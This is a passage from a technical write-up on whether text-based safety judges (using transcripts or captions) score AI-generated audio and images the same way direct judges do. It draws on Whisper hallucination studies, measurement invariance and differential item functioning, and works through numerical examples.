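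The problem is probably smaller for an ordinary voice assistant than for these interviews. Transcripts were more likely to contain invented text when the recordings had longer pauses, and pauses and background noise made up 41 percent of the recording time for people with aphasia, compared with 15 percent for the other speakers. A synthetic voice usually speaks without long gaps, but a generated video may have minutes of music and noise between its few spoken lines.

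Koenecke and colleagues found the invented passages by transcribing everything twice, days or weeks apart. Invented passages usually differed between runs, while correct ones stayed the same. This method misses any invention that came out identically both times, so 1.4 percent is likely an undercount. Testers can use the same method with little extra work. *WildSpeech-Bench* already transcribes each reply three times, but it averages the resulting scores, which hides differences between the transcripts that could reveal an invented passage.

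By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text for only 12 of the 187 problem recordings. Speech recognition services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented none for the same recordings. The researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time, but they had selected the recordings because Whisper failed on them, and other recognisers may fail on different ones. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, invented no harmful text for these recordings, though it repeated the same words over and over on ten of them.

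### Later measurements

Later work shows that the problem persists and affects recognisers other than Whisper. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark invented words in transcripts of business calls produced by seven recognisers, including three made by Nvidia. The team chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed, so the rates of invented words are much higher than in ordinary use.

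Other studies used recordings without speech, for which the only correct transcript is an empty one. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) played Whisper a range of sounds, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports how often it invented text in response. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tried to suppress the invented text by adjusting the recogniser's internal signals. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognisers on noise, and Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, treated silence, music and other sounds separately.

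| Study | Recogniser | Recordings | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Seven recognisers | Difficult speech | 21.4% to 43.8% |
| *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* | Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech sounds | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech sounds | 86.88%, or 27.33% after adjustment |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR | Noise | 25.2% to 29.3% |
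| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Near-silence | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Music | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Other non-speech sounds | 89.9% |

The rates for the same version of Whisper differ widely, partly because the studies used different sounds. The method of counting also affects them. Zolkepli counted only outputs that contained words. If a lone full stop had also counted, Whisper large-v3 would have failed on every recording without speech.

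Testing a speech recogniser on clean speech can hide how often it invents text on video soundtracks. In Zolkepli's search for failures, 54.70 percent of clips from a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise produced one, compared with 0.41 percent of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos that its makers had cut to contain speech.

Most inventions are short fillers such as "you", "okay" and "thank you". These rarely look wrong to a judge, but they can conceal harm. If a model outputs only a scream and the recogniser transcribes it as "Thank you", the judge will pass it. *HALAS* used GPT-4o mini, not people, to rate severity, and found that more than a quarter of the inventions seriously changed the meaning, even for the recognisers whose inventions were mostly minor. Inventions also appeared in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25 percent.

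Transcripts that contain invented text are difficult to filter out. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested for Whisper large-v3 found 58.5 percent of them, and only 53.9 percent of the transcripts it flagged contained invented text. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 35.7 percent, even though it could compare each transcript with the correct text.

A recogniser that invents fewer words may also leave out real speech, including threats that a safety judge then can't find. One version of Whisper tuned for Malay wrote words on only 9.3 percent of Zolkepli's non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41.1 percent of phrases actually spoken in the recordings, compared with 69.8 percent for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by training on recordings without speech and on synthetic speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words on 2.4 percent of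 the near-silent recordings and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases.

### Adding a description of the voice

Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone, and *ParaS2S* tested whether written descriptions can restore it. The study measured whether spoken replies suited the user's words and manner, rather than whether they were safe. A user might say "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" happily or angrily, and a good reply to one tone would not suit the other. Three experts rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how strongly different judges' scores correlated with those ratings.

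All the text judges received transcripts of both the user and the reply, but the information they received about the voices varied. "True labels" are the dataset's record of the user's age, sex, emotion or sarcasm, while "predicted labels" are what models inferred from the recording.

| Judge | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Audio judge (gpt-audio) | 0.618 |
| Text judge with predicted labels for the user and a description of the reply's tone | 0.723 |
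| Text judge with true labels for the user and an emotion tag for the reply | 0.731 |
| Text judge with true labels for the user and nothing about the reply's tone | 0.757 |
| Text judge with true labels for the user and a description of the reply's tone | 0.776 |

The best text judge beat the audio judge by a wide margin, but it had true labels, which a tester wouldn't normally have for real recordings. The text judge with predicted labels is the fairer comparison, and it still beat the audio judge by about 0.1. The judges were also different language models, so the medium may not explain the whole gap.

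The 0.757 correlation is the most informative result for scoring outputs. That judge had no information about how the reply sounded, and adding a description of its tone raised the correlation by only 0.019. Most of the agreement with the experts must therefore have come from the reply's words and the information about the user. This makes sense for appropriateness, since a cheerful sentence is a bad answer to an angry user in almost any voice. The result is weak evidence about whether a description would reveal that harmless words were spoken in a threatening tone.

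Another part of the study isolates the effect of voice by having four speech synthesisers read the same replies aloud. The text judge, working from descriptions, ranked the four in the same order as the experts did. But its average scores for the best and worst synthesiser differed by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.50 for the experts. On a safety test with a fixed threshold for failure, this narrower range could let a cruel voice pass.

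Emotion tags produced worse scores than no information. The researchers suggest that qualities such as "reassuring", "apologetic" and "professional" describe an attitude to the listener, which categories such as happiness and fear don't capture. A free description can use whatever word fits. For safety scoring, words such as "mocking", "pleading" and "threatening" are likely to matter more than the speaker's emotion.

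Converters may also infer the tone from the words. A model given the words "I just lost my job" is likely to report sadness, even if the speaker sounds delighted. To prevent this, the researchers trained their labelling models on the same sentences spoken in different styles, so that the words alone could not predict the right label. Without this training, the correlation fell from 0.723 to 0.701, with the largest drops for emotion and sarcasm.

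### Whether audio judges use the tone

A judge that receives the original recording may still make little use of the voice. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked the audio version of GPT-4o to compare pairs of recordings. With a basic prompt, it was right 46.0 percent of the time about whether two pronunciations matched, and 46.9 percent of the time about which of two recordings of the same speaker was faster. Guessing would have scored 50 percent on each task, and human listeners scored 69.5 and 77.8 percent.

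Joining the two recordings into one audio file raised the pronunciation score to 66.0 percent, so some of the failure came from how the test presented the sound. The speaking-rate score rose only to 54.2 percent. The model also strongly favored whichever recording came last, choosing the second recording as faster in both orders for 49.2 percent of the speaking-rate pairs. Testers should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

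The same kind of judge did much better at ranking whole systems. Manakul and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge words, tone and sound quality separately, then took a majority vote. The resulting ranking of 13 speech systems correlated at 0.91 with people's preferences. Errors on individual recordings partly cancel out when averaged, so a judge can rank systems well despite making many of them.

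*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) introduces a test that a judge can't pass from the words alone. Each item has one sentence spoken in two tones, such as angry and sad, and two replies, one for each tone. In the standard version, the judge gets one recording and chooses the reply that fits. In the comparison version, it gets both recordings and matches them with the replies. A judge that ignores tone would be right half the time in either version.

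When prompted to focus on the user's emotion, Gemini 3 Pro was right 91.0 percent of the time when given both recordings, but only 65.3 percent when given one. Without that instruction, it was right 55.2 percent of the time with one recording. GPT-4o and most of the other judges stayed close to 50 percent whether they were given one recording or both. The one-recording test is closer to how evaluators normally use a judge, so a good result on side-by-side comparisons may greatly overstate how well a judge will do in practice.

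To find out where the judges went wrong, Miller and colleagues also asked them which emotion the speaker in each item expressed and, with the emotion given in writing, which reply suited it. Gemini 3 Pro still chose the wrong reply from the recording in 26 percent of the items where it had answered both questions correctly. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

The two failures need different remedies. A judge like Gemini 3 Pro might do better if it first wrote down the tone and then scored the reply using that description. With GPT-4o, the same step would mostly produce wrong labels. Newer models may have fewer of these problems, and a tester can check by asking them the same three questions about a sample of recordings.

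The test concerns the user's tone, so it is indirect evidence of how well a judge would notice a threatening tone in a model's reply. The pattern of failures was nearly the same for recordings of real people and synthetic voices. Five people each judged a sample of the short items, and their accuracy ranged from 62 to 100 percent. A reference rating of tone from a single listener could therefore be little better than the judge it is meant to check.

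## Testing whether text-based and direct scores share a scale

Two scoring methods can rank outputs in a similar order and still disagree about how many are unsafe. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 configurations of language-model judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Every configuration matched the workers' ordering of pairs of answers more often than chance. But the workers found 61.1 percent of the answers acceptable, while the configurations ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent. Although this evidence is indirect, because the answers were all written and the ratings concerned quality rather than harm, a tester who replaces direct scoring with text-based scoring could face the same problem. Psychologists developed a formal way to check for it so that they could compare test scores across groups of people.

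### The definition of measurement invariance

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, calls a score measurement invariant if

F(y | ξ, g) = F(y | ξ)

Here F is the distribution of the score y, ξ is the true level of the construct, and g is the group. Under this definition, people with the same true level have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. The groups can still have different average scores. If people in one country are more anxious on average than people in another, a sound anxiety test gives them a higher average score. Meredith credits the definition to earlier work by Mellenbergh.

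The terms carry over to safety scoring like this:

| Psychological testing | Safety scoring |
|---|---|
| A test-taker | An image, recording or video |
| A trait, such as anxiety | How harmful the output is |
| A test item | A question in the rubric |
| A group, such as a country | A condition: text-based or direct scoring |

*Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* has already compared two questionnaires about children by treating the two methods as if they were two groups.

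The definition concerns the whole distribution because two sets of scores can have the same average but different failure rates. Suppose 100 pictures are equally violent, and a judge who sees them gives 60 a score of 2 and 40 a score of 3. The same judge gives 80 a 3 and 20 a 0 when working from captions. The average is 2.4 both times, but if a score of 3 counts as a failure, the failure rate doubles from 40 to 80 percent.

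### A factor model for outputs scored twice

Nobody can observe the true level of harm directly. Factor analysis estimates it from several questions whose scores should rise and fall together. For graphic violence, a rubric might ask how severe the injury is, how closely the picture shows it and how distressing most viewers would find it, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The model for each question is

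score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the average score of outputs with none of the construct. The loading is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one point, and the error is the rest of the score. With an intercept of 0.2 and a loading of 0.9, a picture with a true level of 2 has an expected score of 2.0. If it scores 2.3, the error is 0.3.

Most invariance studies compare separate groups of people. Here a tester scores the same outputs twice, as when psychologists test the same children at different ages. The Change Lab's *Longitudinal Factor Analysis* (2024) demonstrates this repeated-measures design with an intelligence test for children. With three questions and two conditions, each picture has six scores. Errors on the same question are likely to be related across conditions. For example, a judge might overrate the injury in a picture of stage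 blood whether it is given the picture or the caption "a man covered in blood". The factor model should let those errors correlate. Otherwise, shared errors will be counted as agreement about the construct.

Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain that a difference in average scores can come from a difference in the construct or from a change in how the construct relates to the score. Scoring the same outputs both directly and through text rules out the first, because captioning a picture doesn't make it less violent. Any systematic difference must then come from the measurement.

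A standard repeated-measures model doesn't assume this. It lets the construct's average level differ between occasions, because children do change between tests. If captions lowered all three scores by half a point, and the questions had equal loadings, the model could fit the whole drop as a decrease in how violent the pictures were, and the test would show no measurement problem. A tester should therefore constrain the construct's average and spread to be equal in both conditions.

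The construct should also be almost perfectly correlated across the two conditions, so that pictures with more of it in one condition have more of it in the other. If the estimated correlation between the text-based and direct versions is only 0.7, the two conditions are partly measuring different things, even if every intercept and loading matches.

### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test invariance in four steps, each adding a requirement. The first three rows below adapt a summary in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023). The last row follows from Meredith's argument about selecting people by their scores.

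| Level | What must be equal in both conditions | What a tester can then compare across conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the construct | No numbers yet |
| Metric, or weak | Loadings as well | Sizes of differences |
| Scalar, or strong | Intercepts as well | Average levels of harm |
| Strict | Error variances as well | Failure rates |

Configural invariance fails if a question stops reflecting the construct after conversion to text. For example, captions rarely mention how close the camera is to a wound, so a judge that reads them may have to guess when asked how closely the picture shows the injury. That question's loading would then be near zero in the text condition, and the text-based score would measure a narrower construct than the direct score.

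The examples below use the direct score as the scale for true harm, with an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1. Metric invariance fails if the text-based loading is only 0.5. Suppose the true averages are 1.0 for generator A and 3.0 for generator B. Their text-based averages are 0.5 and 1.5, so the ranking is right but the gap is half its true size. If a developer reduced the violence in a model's pictures from 3.0 to 1.0, the text-based scores would show only half of the improvement.

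If the loadings match but the text-based intercept is 0.5 lower, scalar invariance fails. Every output scores half a point lower, so the ranking and the differences between outputs stay the same. But an output with a true level of 2.2 scores 1.7, which changes its label from unsafe to safe if the cut-off is 2.0. The effect is the same as using a more lenient judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes the same point about human examiners, who can agree equally well with a standard but differ in how severely they mark.

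Meredith found a failure of this kind in the cognitive test scores of 86 women and 71 men. A model with the same loadings for both sexes fitted well only if it allowed other differences between them. On some tests, including a subtraction and multiplication test, men and women with the same underlying abilities had different average scores.

Strict invariance concerns the size of the errors. Suppose an output fails if it scores above 2.0, its true level is 1.7, and the errors are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 0.3 under direct scoring, the output has a 16 percent chance of failing. If captioning raises the standard deviation to 0.6, the chance rises to 31 percent, although the average score is still 1.7. For an output with a true level of 2.3, the extra noise lowers the chance of failing from 84 to 69 percent. Noisier scoring makes a generator look worse if most of its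 outputs are just below the cut-off, and better if most are just above it.

Psychologists disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* did not test for it because it doesn't affect comparisons of average levels, and Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test for it either. Wu, Li and Zumbo regard it as necessary for comparing constructs at all. Meredith calls it essential for people who use tests in practice, on grounds of fairness, because equally qualified applicants have different chances of selection if a test is noisier for one group. Safety evaluators face a similar problem because they usually publish the share of outputs that cross a threshold.

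Pass rates can differ widely even when average scores nearly match. In Lyu and Thompson's results, the judge GPT-OSS-120B scored answers only 0.12 points higher on average than the workers did on a nine-point scale, but it accepted 78.4 percent of them, compared with the workers' 61.1 percent. Its scores varied less than theirs and clustered near the cut-off. Adjusting judges' scores to predict the workers' average ratings still left a typical error of 10.7 percentage points in the acceptance rate. Adjusting the probability of acceptance directly cut the error to 0.1 percentage points or less. However, a constant estimated from the workers' ratings did about as well without any judge, so an accurate overall rate doesn't prove the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

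### How to compare the models

A tester fits the configural model first, then adds equal loadings, equal intercepts and equal error variances in turn. Statisticians call these models nested because each is the previous model with extra restrictions. The restrictions can't improve the fit, so the tester checks how much worse it becomes at each level.

The traditional measure is the change in chi-square, which tests whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce. In a very large sample, it can lead researchers to reject a model over a trivial difference, such as an intercept that is lower by 0.02. Many researchers therefore accept a restriction if the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1, falls by no more than about 0.01. *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams* also allows a change of up to 0.015 in the RMSEA and 0.030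 in the SRMR. The SRMR limit drops to 0.015 once the intercepts or error variances are also held equal.

These criteria can give conflicting results. *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students’ perception, motivation, and performance* tested whether its measures worked the same way across genders. Constraining the intercepts to be equal raised chi-square by 70.15 for 15 restrictions, an increase that would occur less than once in a thousand times if the intercepts really were equal. But the CFI fell only from 0.976 to 0.966, and the study accepted scalar invariance.

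The choice of criterion may determine the result of an invariance test. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that psychological studies that reported indices such as the CFI tended to report higher levels of invariance. *Structural validation of a brief, multidimensional measure of psychological flexibility and inflexibility* notes that no criteria are universally accepted, and it requires a model to meet at least two of three criteria.

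For a safety evaluation, the practical question is how many verdicts the conversion changes. None of these indices measures that, but a tester can count the changed verdicts. If lowering every direct score by the estimated 0.5 points moves 40 of 1,000 outputs below the cut-off, the failure rate falls by four percentage points, whatever the CFI is. It makes sense to decide how large a change is tolerable before fitting any model, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a rule that the scores pass.

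### Yes-or-no and ordinal ratings

Many safety judges return only "safe" or "unsafe", or a whole number from 1 to 5. The factor model then needs an extra step. It assumes that the judge has an underlying impression of the output on a continuous scale and answers "unsafe" when the impression crosses a threshold. If the impression has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, the probability of an "unsafe" verdict is

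P(unsafe | ξ) = Φ((ξ − τ) / σ)

Here τ is the threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. With τ at 2.0 and ξ at 1.7, the probabilities are again 16 percent when σ is 0.3 and 31 percent when σ is 0.6. A five-point rating works the same way but has four thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring scores. A tester checks whether both the intercepts and these thresholds are equal for captions and originals.

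Yes-or-no verdicts contain less information than finer scores about what went wrong. Doubling the noise has the same effect on the verdicts as halving both the loading and the threshold, so a tester can't tell from the verdicts alone whether captions made the judge less consistent or less sensitive. Meredith notes that, under this model, the curve relating the construct to the verdict is the same in every group only if strict invariance holds for the underlying impressions. A tester who wants to find the cause can ask the judge for scores on a finer scale and apply the cut-off afterwards.

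Item response theory, a family of models for test questions, describes the same curves in different terms. A question's difficulty is the level of the construct at which a positive answer becomes likely, and its discrimination is how steeply the curve rises there. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both approaches to check whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable.

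*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) extends these models to questions with pictures. It splits each question's difficulty and discrimination into a base value and separate contributions from the image, the text and the two together. The study measures how well AI models answer these questions, so it is indirect evidence about scoring outputs. But the same split could show whether a rubric question becomes harder to answer, or less informative, when the judge receives a caption.

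### When conversion affects one generator more than another

The examples so far assume that captions affect every generator's outputs in the same way. Suppose instead that generator A produces photographs, which the captioner describes accurately, while generator B produces oil paintings, in which the captioner tends to understate injuries. Converting the images to text then lowers B's score by one point and leaves A's unchanged.

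| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True level of harm | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Text-based score | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Text-based score after adding 0.5 to both | 2.5 | 2.0 |

B is more harmful, but the text-based scores make A look worse. If the tester pools equal numbers of outputs from both, the average loss is half a point, the same as when every output lost half a point. Adding half a point to every score, as in the last row, corrects the overall average but leaves the ranking wrong.

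Meredith points out that a score can be invariant for one way of grouping people and not for another. Here the tester has to check invariance across scoring conditions and across generators. Ranking generators from captions requires that the intercepts and loadings in the text condition be the same for every generator, and that the loadings be positive. The intercepts and loadings don't have to match those of direct scoring, so a leaderboard could correctly identify the most harmful generator even if every failure rate on it is wrong.

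Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found this kind of uneven shift when people rated the same AI replies as text or as synthetic speech. The study had two replies to each of 100 prompts, and about nine people rated each reply in each medium on a scale from 1 to 100. Text was rated about six points lower on average. If that had been the only difference, the two groups would still have preferred the same replies. But the medium also changed how much people preferred one reply to the other, and this effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The same reply had the higher average in both media for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is hardly more than chance.

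Part of that disagreement is probably noise, because an average of nine ratings isn't very stable. The researchers had also removed offensive or distressing replies, and people rated how good the replies were, not how harmful. But the words were identical in both versions, so a perfect transcript would not have prevented the shift.

A simple check is to calculate the average difference between text-based scores and reference ratings for each generator. In the example, this is 0 for A and −1 for B. Reference ratings are safer to compare against than a direct judge's scores, because the judge may also treat photographs and paintings differently.

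### When only some questions work the same way

Leitgöb and colleagues report that full invariance is rare in survey research, and it will probably be rare in safety scoring too. Partial invariance is a weaker standard that requires only some questions to have equal loadings and intercepts in both conditions. The usual minimum is two such questions. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found this minimum insufficient, and later simulations in which it worked well under various conditions. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of reported tests.

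Suppose a rubric for spoken replies has four questions, two about threats and insults in the words and two about how hostile and frightening the voice sounds. Scoring transcripts instead of audio doesn't change the first two scores but lowers the other two by 0.8 points each, so the average of all four falls by 0.4. A partial-invariance model uses the two unaffected questions to put the transcript and audio scores on one scale, then estimates how much transcripts lower the other two. Lai (2021) describes this as an established strategy for repeated measurements, at least when the differences are mild to moderate.

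The correction applies to the model's estimate, but evaluators normally publish a plain average of the scores, which is still 0.4 too low unless they recalculate it. Adding 0.4 to every reply's score would fix the overall average but wouldn't identify the replies that had a hostile voice.

The questions chosen for the common scale also affect what it measures. In this example both questions concern words, so the scale mostly reflects verbal harm and could miss a shift from cruel words to a cruel voice. A tester can use item-by-item tests to find questions that behave the same in both conditions, but should also make sure that those questions cover the harms that matter.

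Other methods allow every question to differ slightly. One assumes that the differences are small and centred on zero, and another looks for the solution in which most questions match and only a few differ much. Leitgöb and colleagues warn against the first method when differences are large or systematic, because it pulls the unusual questions towards the average and distorts the others. A captioner that consistently leaves out wounds causes a systematic difference.

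### Personality tests given to language models

Researchers have applied invariance testing to AI, though to a different problem. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue against interpreting a language model's score on a human test as evidence of a human trait. Their example is a personality questionnaire item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36 percent of the variation in people's answers and about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

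They also explain why similar averages are weak evidence. Human averages on such questionnaires are often near the middle of the scale. Some items are worded in the opposite direction, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can also end up near the middle. Safety scores have an equivalent problem at the bottom of the scale. If 95 percent of a generator's outputs are harmless, a judge that gives everything the lowest score will have nearly the right average without detecting any harm.

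Consistent answers can be misleading too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of three language models in which the factor model fitted very badly even where answers to related items looked consistent. The language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. A text judge might likewise give similar scores on every rubric question because one alarming word in the caption raises them all.

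The comparison with personality tests is imperfect. Sühr and colleagues compared two kinds of test-taker, using GPT-4's answers to a questionnaire and published results for people, while a safety tester scores one set of outputs in two ways. The safety tester's problem is easier in one respect, because nobody has to ask whether a picture has the same kind of harm before and after captioning.

### Objections to using invariance tests

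Equal intercepts and loadings don't prove that either method measures harm. Both could miss the threat in the birthday card that shows an abused woman's new house, and their scores would still match. Widaman, Ferrer and Conger write that scores which pass the test are on the same metric, but that metric could still be the wrong one. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in language-model judges, which scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes but only 0.319 for responding to changes in what they were meant to measure.

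Invariance is necessary but not sufficient, as Sühr and colleagues also say. A tester can add reference ratings from people who know the relevant background as a third condition. It also helps to make pairs of outputs that differ only in the harm, such as the same reply spoken kindly and then cruelly, and check whether both the text-based and direct scores change.

Another objection is that harm may not be a single trait. The factor model is reflective, meaning it assumes that the construct causes the scores, as an infection causes both a fever and a cough. But overall harm may be formative, meaning that its parts add up to it, as rent and food add up to the cost of living. A generator that produces convincing forgeries doesn't necessarily produce gore, so those scores need not rise and fall together. If they don't, a one-factor model of a rubric that includes both would fit badly even if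 the captions were perfect.

This is a good reason not to fit one model to a whole safety policy. A tester can instead fit separate models for graphic violence, deception and other harms, with at least three questions for each. If a single harm has unrelated parts, the tester can compare text-based scores with reference ratings for each part. Meredith's general definition requires only that outputs with the same true level have the same distribution of scores, so it doesn't require a factor model.

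The samples are a harder problem. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what a representative sample of AI models would be, since many of the thousands available derive from a few originals. A safety evaluation might cover five generators with 200 outputs each. That looks like 1,000 observations, but outputs from one generator resemble each other. If the correlation between them is ρ, a sample of n outputs with m from each generator carries about as much information about an overall average as this many independent ones:

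n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between outputs from the same generator is 0.05, the 1,000 outputs provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. A test that treats them all as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. Collecting more outputs from the same five generators hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 100. A tester can still check whether captions work for those five by using enough prompts and resampling whole prompts instead of single outputs to estimate the uncertainty. But the result may not hold for a sixth generator with a different visual style, so the tester would need new reference ratings before adding it to the comparison.

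## Finding the items and groups that conversion treats differently

A conversion problem may affect only some harms or some speakers, and average scores can hide it. For example, a speech recogniser might transcribe threats accurately in most voices but garble them in one accent. Psychologists look for this kind of problem in exams by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), which helps them find questions that may be unfair to some groups. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), an introduction from Educational Testing Service (ETS), defines DIF as a substantial difference in how groups perform on a question when their members have about the same knowledge and skill.

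In safety scoring, an accent shows differential item functioning (DIF) if the judge flags outputs in that accent more or less often than equally harmful outputs in another accent.

### Why flag rates are not enough

*DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, the overall difference between two groups' results. Suppose a judge flags 40 percent of mild outputs and 80 percent of severe ones, whatever the voice's accent. A voice that produces 80 mild outputs and 20 severe ones gets 48 flags, while a voice that produces 20 mild and 80 severe gets 72. The impact is large, but there is no DIF because the second voice's outputs are more harmful.

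Equal flag rates can also hide DIF. The judge might flag only 25 percent of mild outputs and 65 percent of severe ones in a second accent, and so miss more harm there than in the first. But if a voice with the first accent produces 600 mild and 200 severe outputs, and a voice with the second produces 300 mild and 500 severe, each gets 400 flags, a failure rate of 50 percent.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found a large impact but no DIF between closed and open models on HarmBench, which tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but when the researchers compared models with similar overall scores, none of the 398 items showed DIF. The models' answers were all written, so this is only indirect evidence about conversion.

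### Harm categories and groups of people

A tester can find out which harm categories score differently after conversion by scoring the same outputs directly and from text, then comparing the verdicts within each category. A tester can also check whether text-based scoring treats different speakers or depicted people equally by comparing outputs of the same severity that feature different people.

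A problem may show up in only one of these comparisons. Transcripts could make threatening voices look less harmful by the same amount in every accent, so the category's score would fall without any DIF between accents. Or they could lose many of the threats in one rare accent, which would barely change the category's average.

### An accent example

Suppose a tester collects spoken replies in two accents. Trained raters listen to each reply and classify it as mild or severe. Each accent has 100 mild and 100 severe replies. A judge then reads the transcripts and flags replies. Psychologists call the group they are concerned about the focal group and the comparison group the reference group.

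| Severity according to raters | Reference accent: flagged | Reference accent: not flagged | Focal accent: flagged | Focal accent: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| Severe | 80 | 20 | 65 | 35 |

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the two rows into one comparison:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of flagged and unflagged replies in the reference accent, C and D are the same counts for the focal accent, and N is the row total. The mild replies contribute 40 × 75 / 200 = 15 to the top of the fraction and 60 × 25 / 200 = 7.5 to the bottom. The severe replies contribute 14 and 6.5. The result is 29/14, or 2.07, so at the same severity the odds of a flag are about twice as high in the reference accent.

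ETS converts this ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

delta = −2.35 ln α

Here delta is −1.71. On an exam, a negative delta means that a question is harder for the focal group, which puts those test-takers at a disadvantage. In safety scoring, it means that the judge misses more harm in replies spoken in the focal accent. This hurts the people who hear the unflagged replies and inflates the developer's safety score.

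*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates deltas into percentages. If half of the reference group answers a question correctly, a delta of −1 means that about 39 percent of equally able people in the focal group answer it correctly, and a delta of −1.5 means about 35 percent. By the same calculation, a delta of −1.71 means about 33 percent.

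### Classes A, B and C

ETS sorts questions into three classes by the size of delta and whether the result could be due to chance. Zieky gives the rules, ignoring the sign:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, little or no DIF | Delta is below 1 or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, small to moderate DIF | Everything else |
| C, the most DIF | Delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

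The delta in the accent example has a standard error of about 0.53. It is more than three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is only 1.3 standard errors beyond −1, so its size isn't significantly greater than 1. The result falls in class B for this reason, even though the size of the delta exceeds 1.5. With the same percentages but 150 replies in each cell instead of 100, it would just reach class C.

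The 15-point gap in the accent example counts as negligible, moderate or large depending on the convention. Cichrová and colleagues list the classes by size alone, which would put it in class C (large). They also describe a measure based on how much adding group membership improves a regression model's fit, the change in Nagelkerke's R². In this example it is 0.030, below the usual limit of 0.035 for negligible DIF. In simulations, they found that some common measures classify DIF inconsistently, and they propose revised cut-offs.

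A tester who acted only on class C would do nothing about the accent gap. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the class C rule often fails to detect DIF even in large samples. For safety, the number of missed harms matters more than the class, and here the judge misses 35 of 100 severe replies in the focal accent and 20 in the reference accent.

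Testing many questions and groups also produces false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a test flags only about 5 percent of items, many of those flags may be due to chance. Stewart and colleagues guarded against this by simulating 5,000 sets of results without DIF. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded the largest statistic in 95 percent of the simulations.

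### When the gap changes with severity

DIF is uniform if the judge flags one group more often at every level of severity. It is non-uniform if the gap changes with severity or even reverses. Logistic regression can detect both:

log odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁ × severity + β₂ × group + β₃ × severity × group

The group variable is 0 for the reference accent and 1 for the focal accent. β₂ measures uniform DIF in a model without the last term, and β₃ measures how much the gap between the accents changes with severity. In the accent example, β₃ is −0.07 with a standard error of 0.45, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. Without the β₃ term, β₂ is about −0.73, and multiplying it by 2.35 gives −1.71, the same delta as before.

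The Mantel–Haenszel ratio can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose the judge still flags 40 mild replies in the reference accent and 25 in the focal accent, but now flags 65 severe replies in the reference accent and 80 in the focal accent. This could happen if the recogniser drops quiet threats in the focal accent but turns shouted ones into garbled text that the judge flags. The two gaps cancel, so the ratio is exactly 1 and delta is 0. In the regression, β₃ is 1.46, which shows the gap reverses.

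### What to match on

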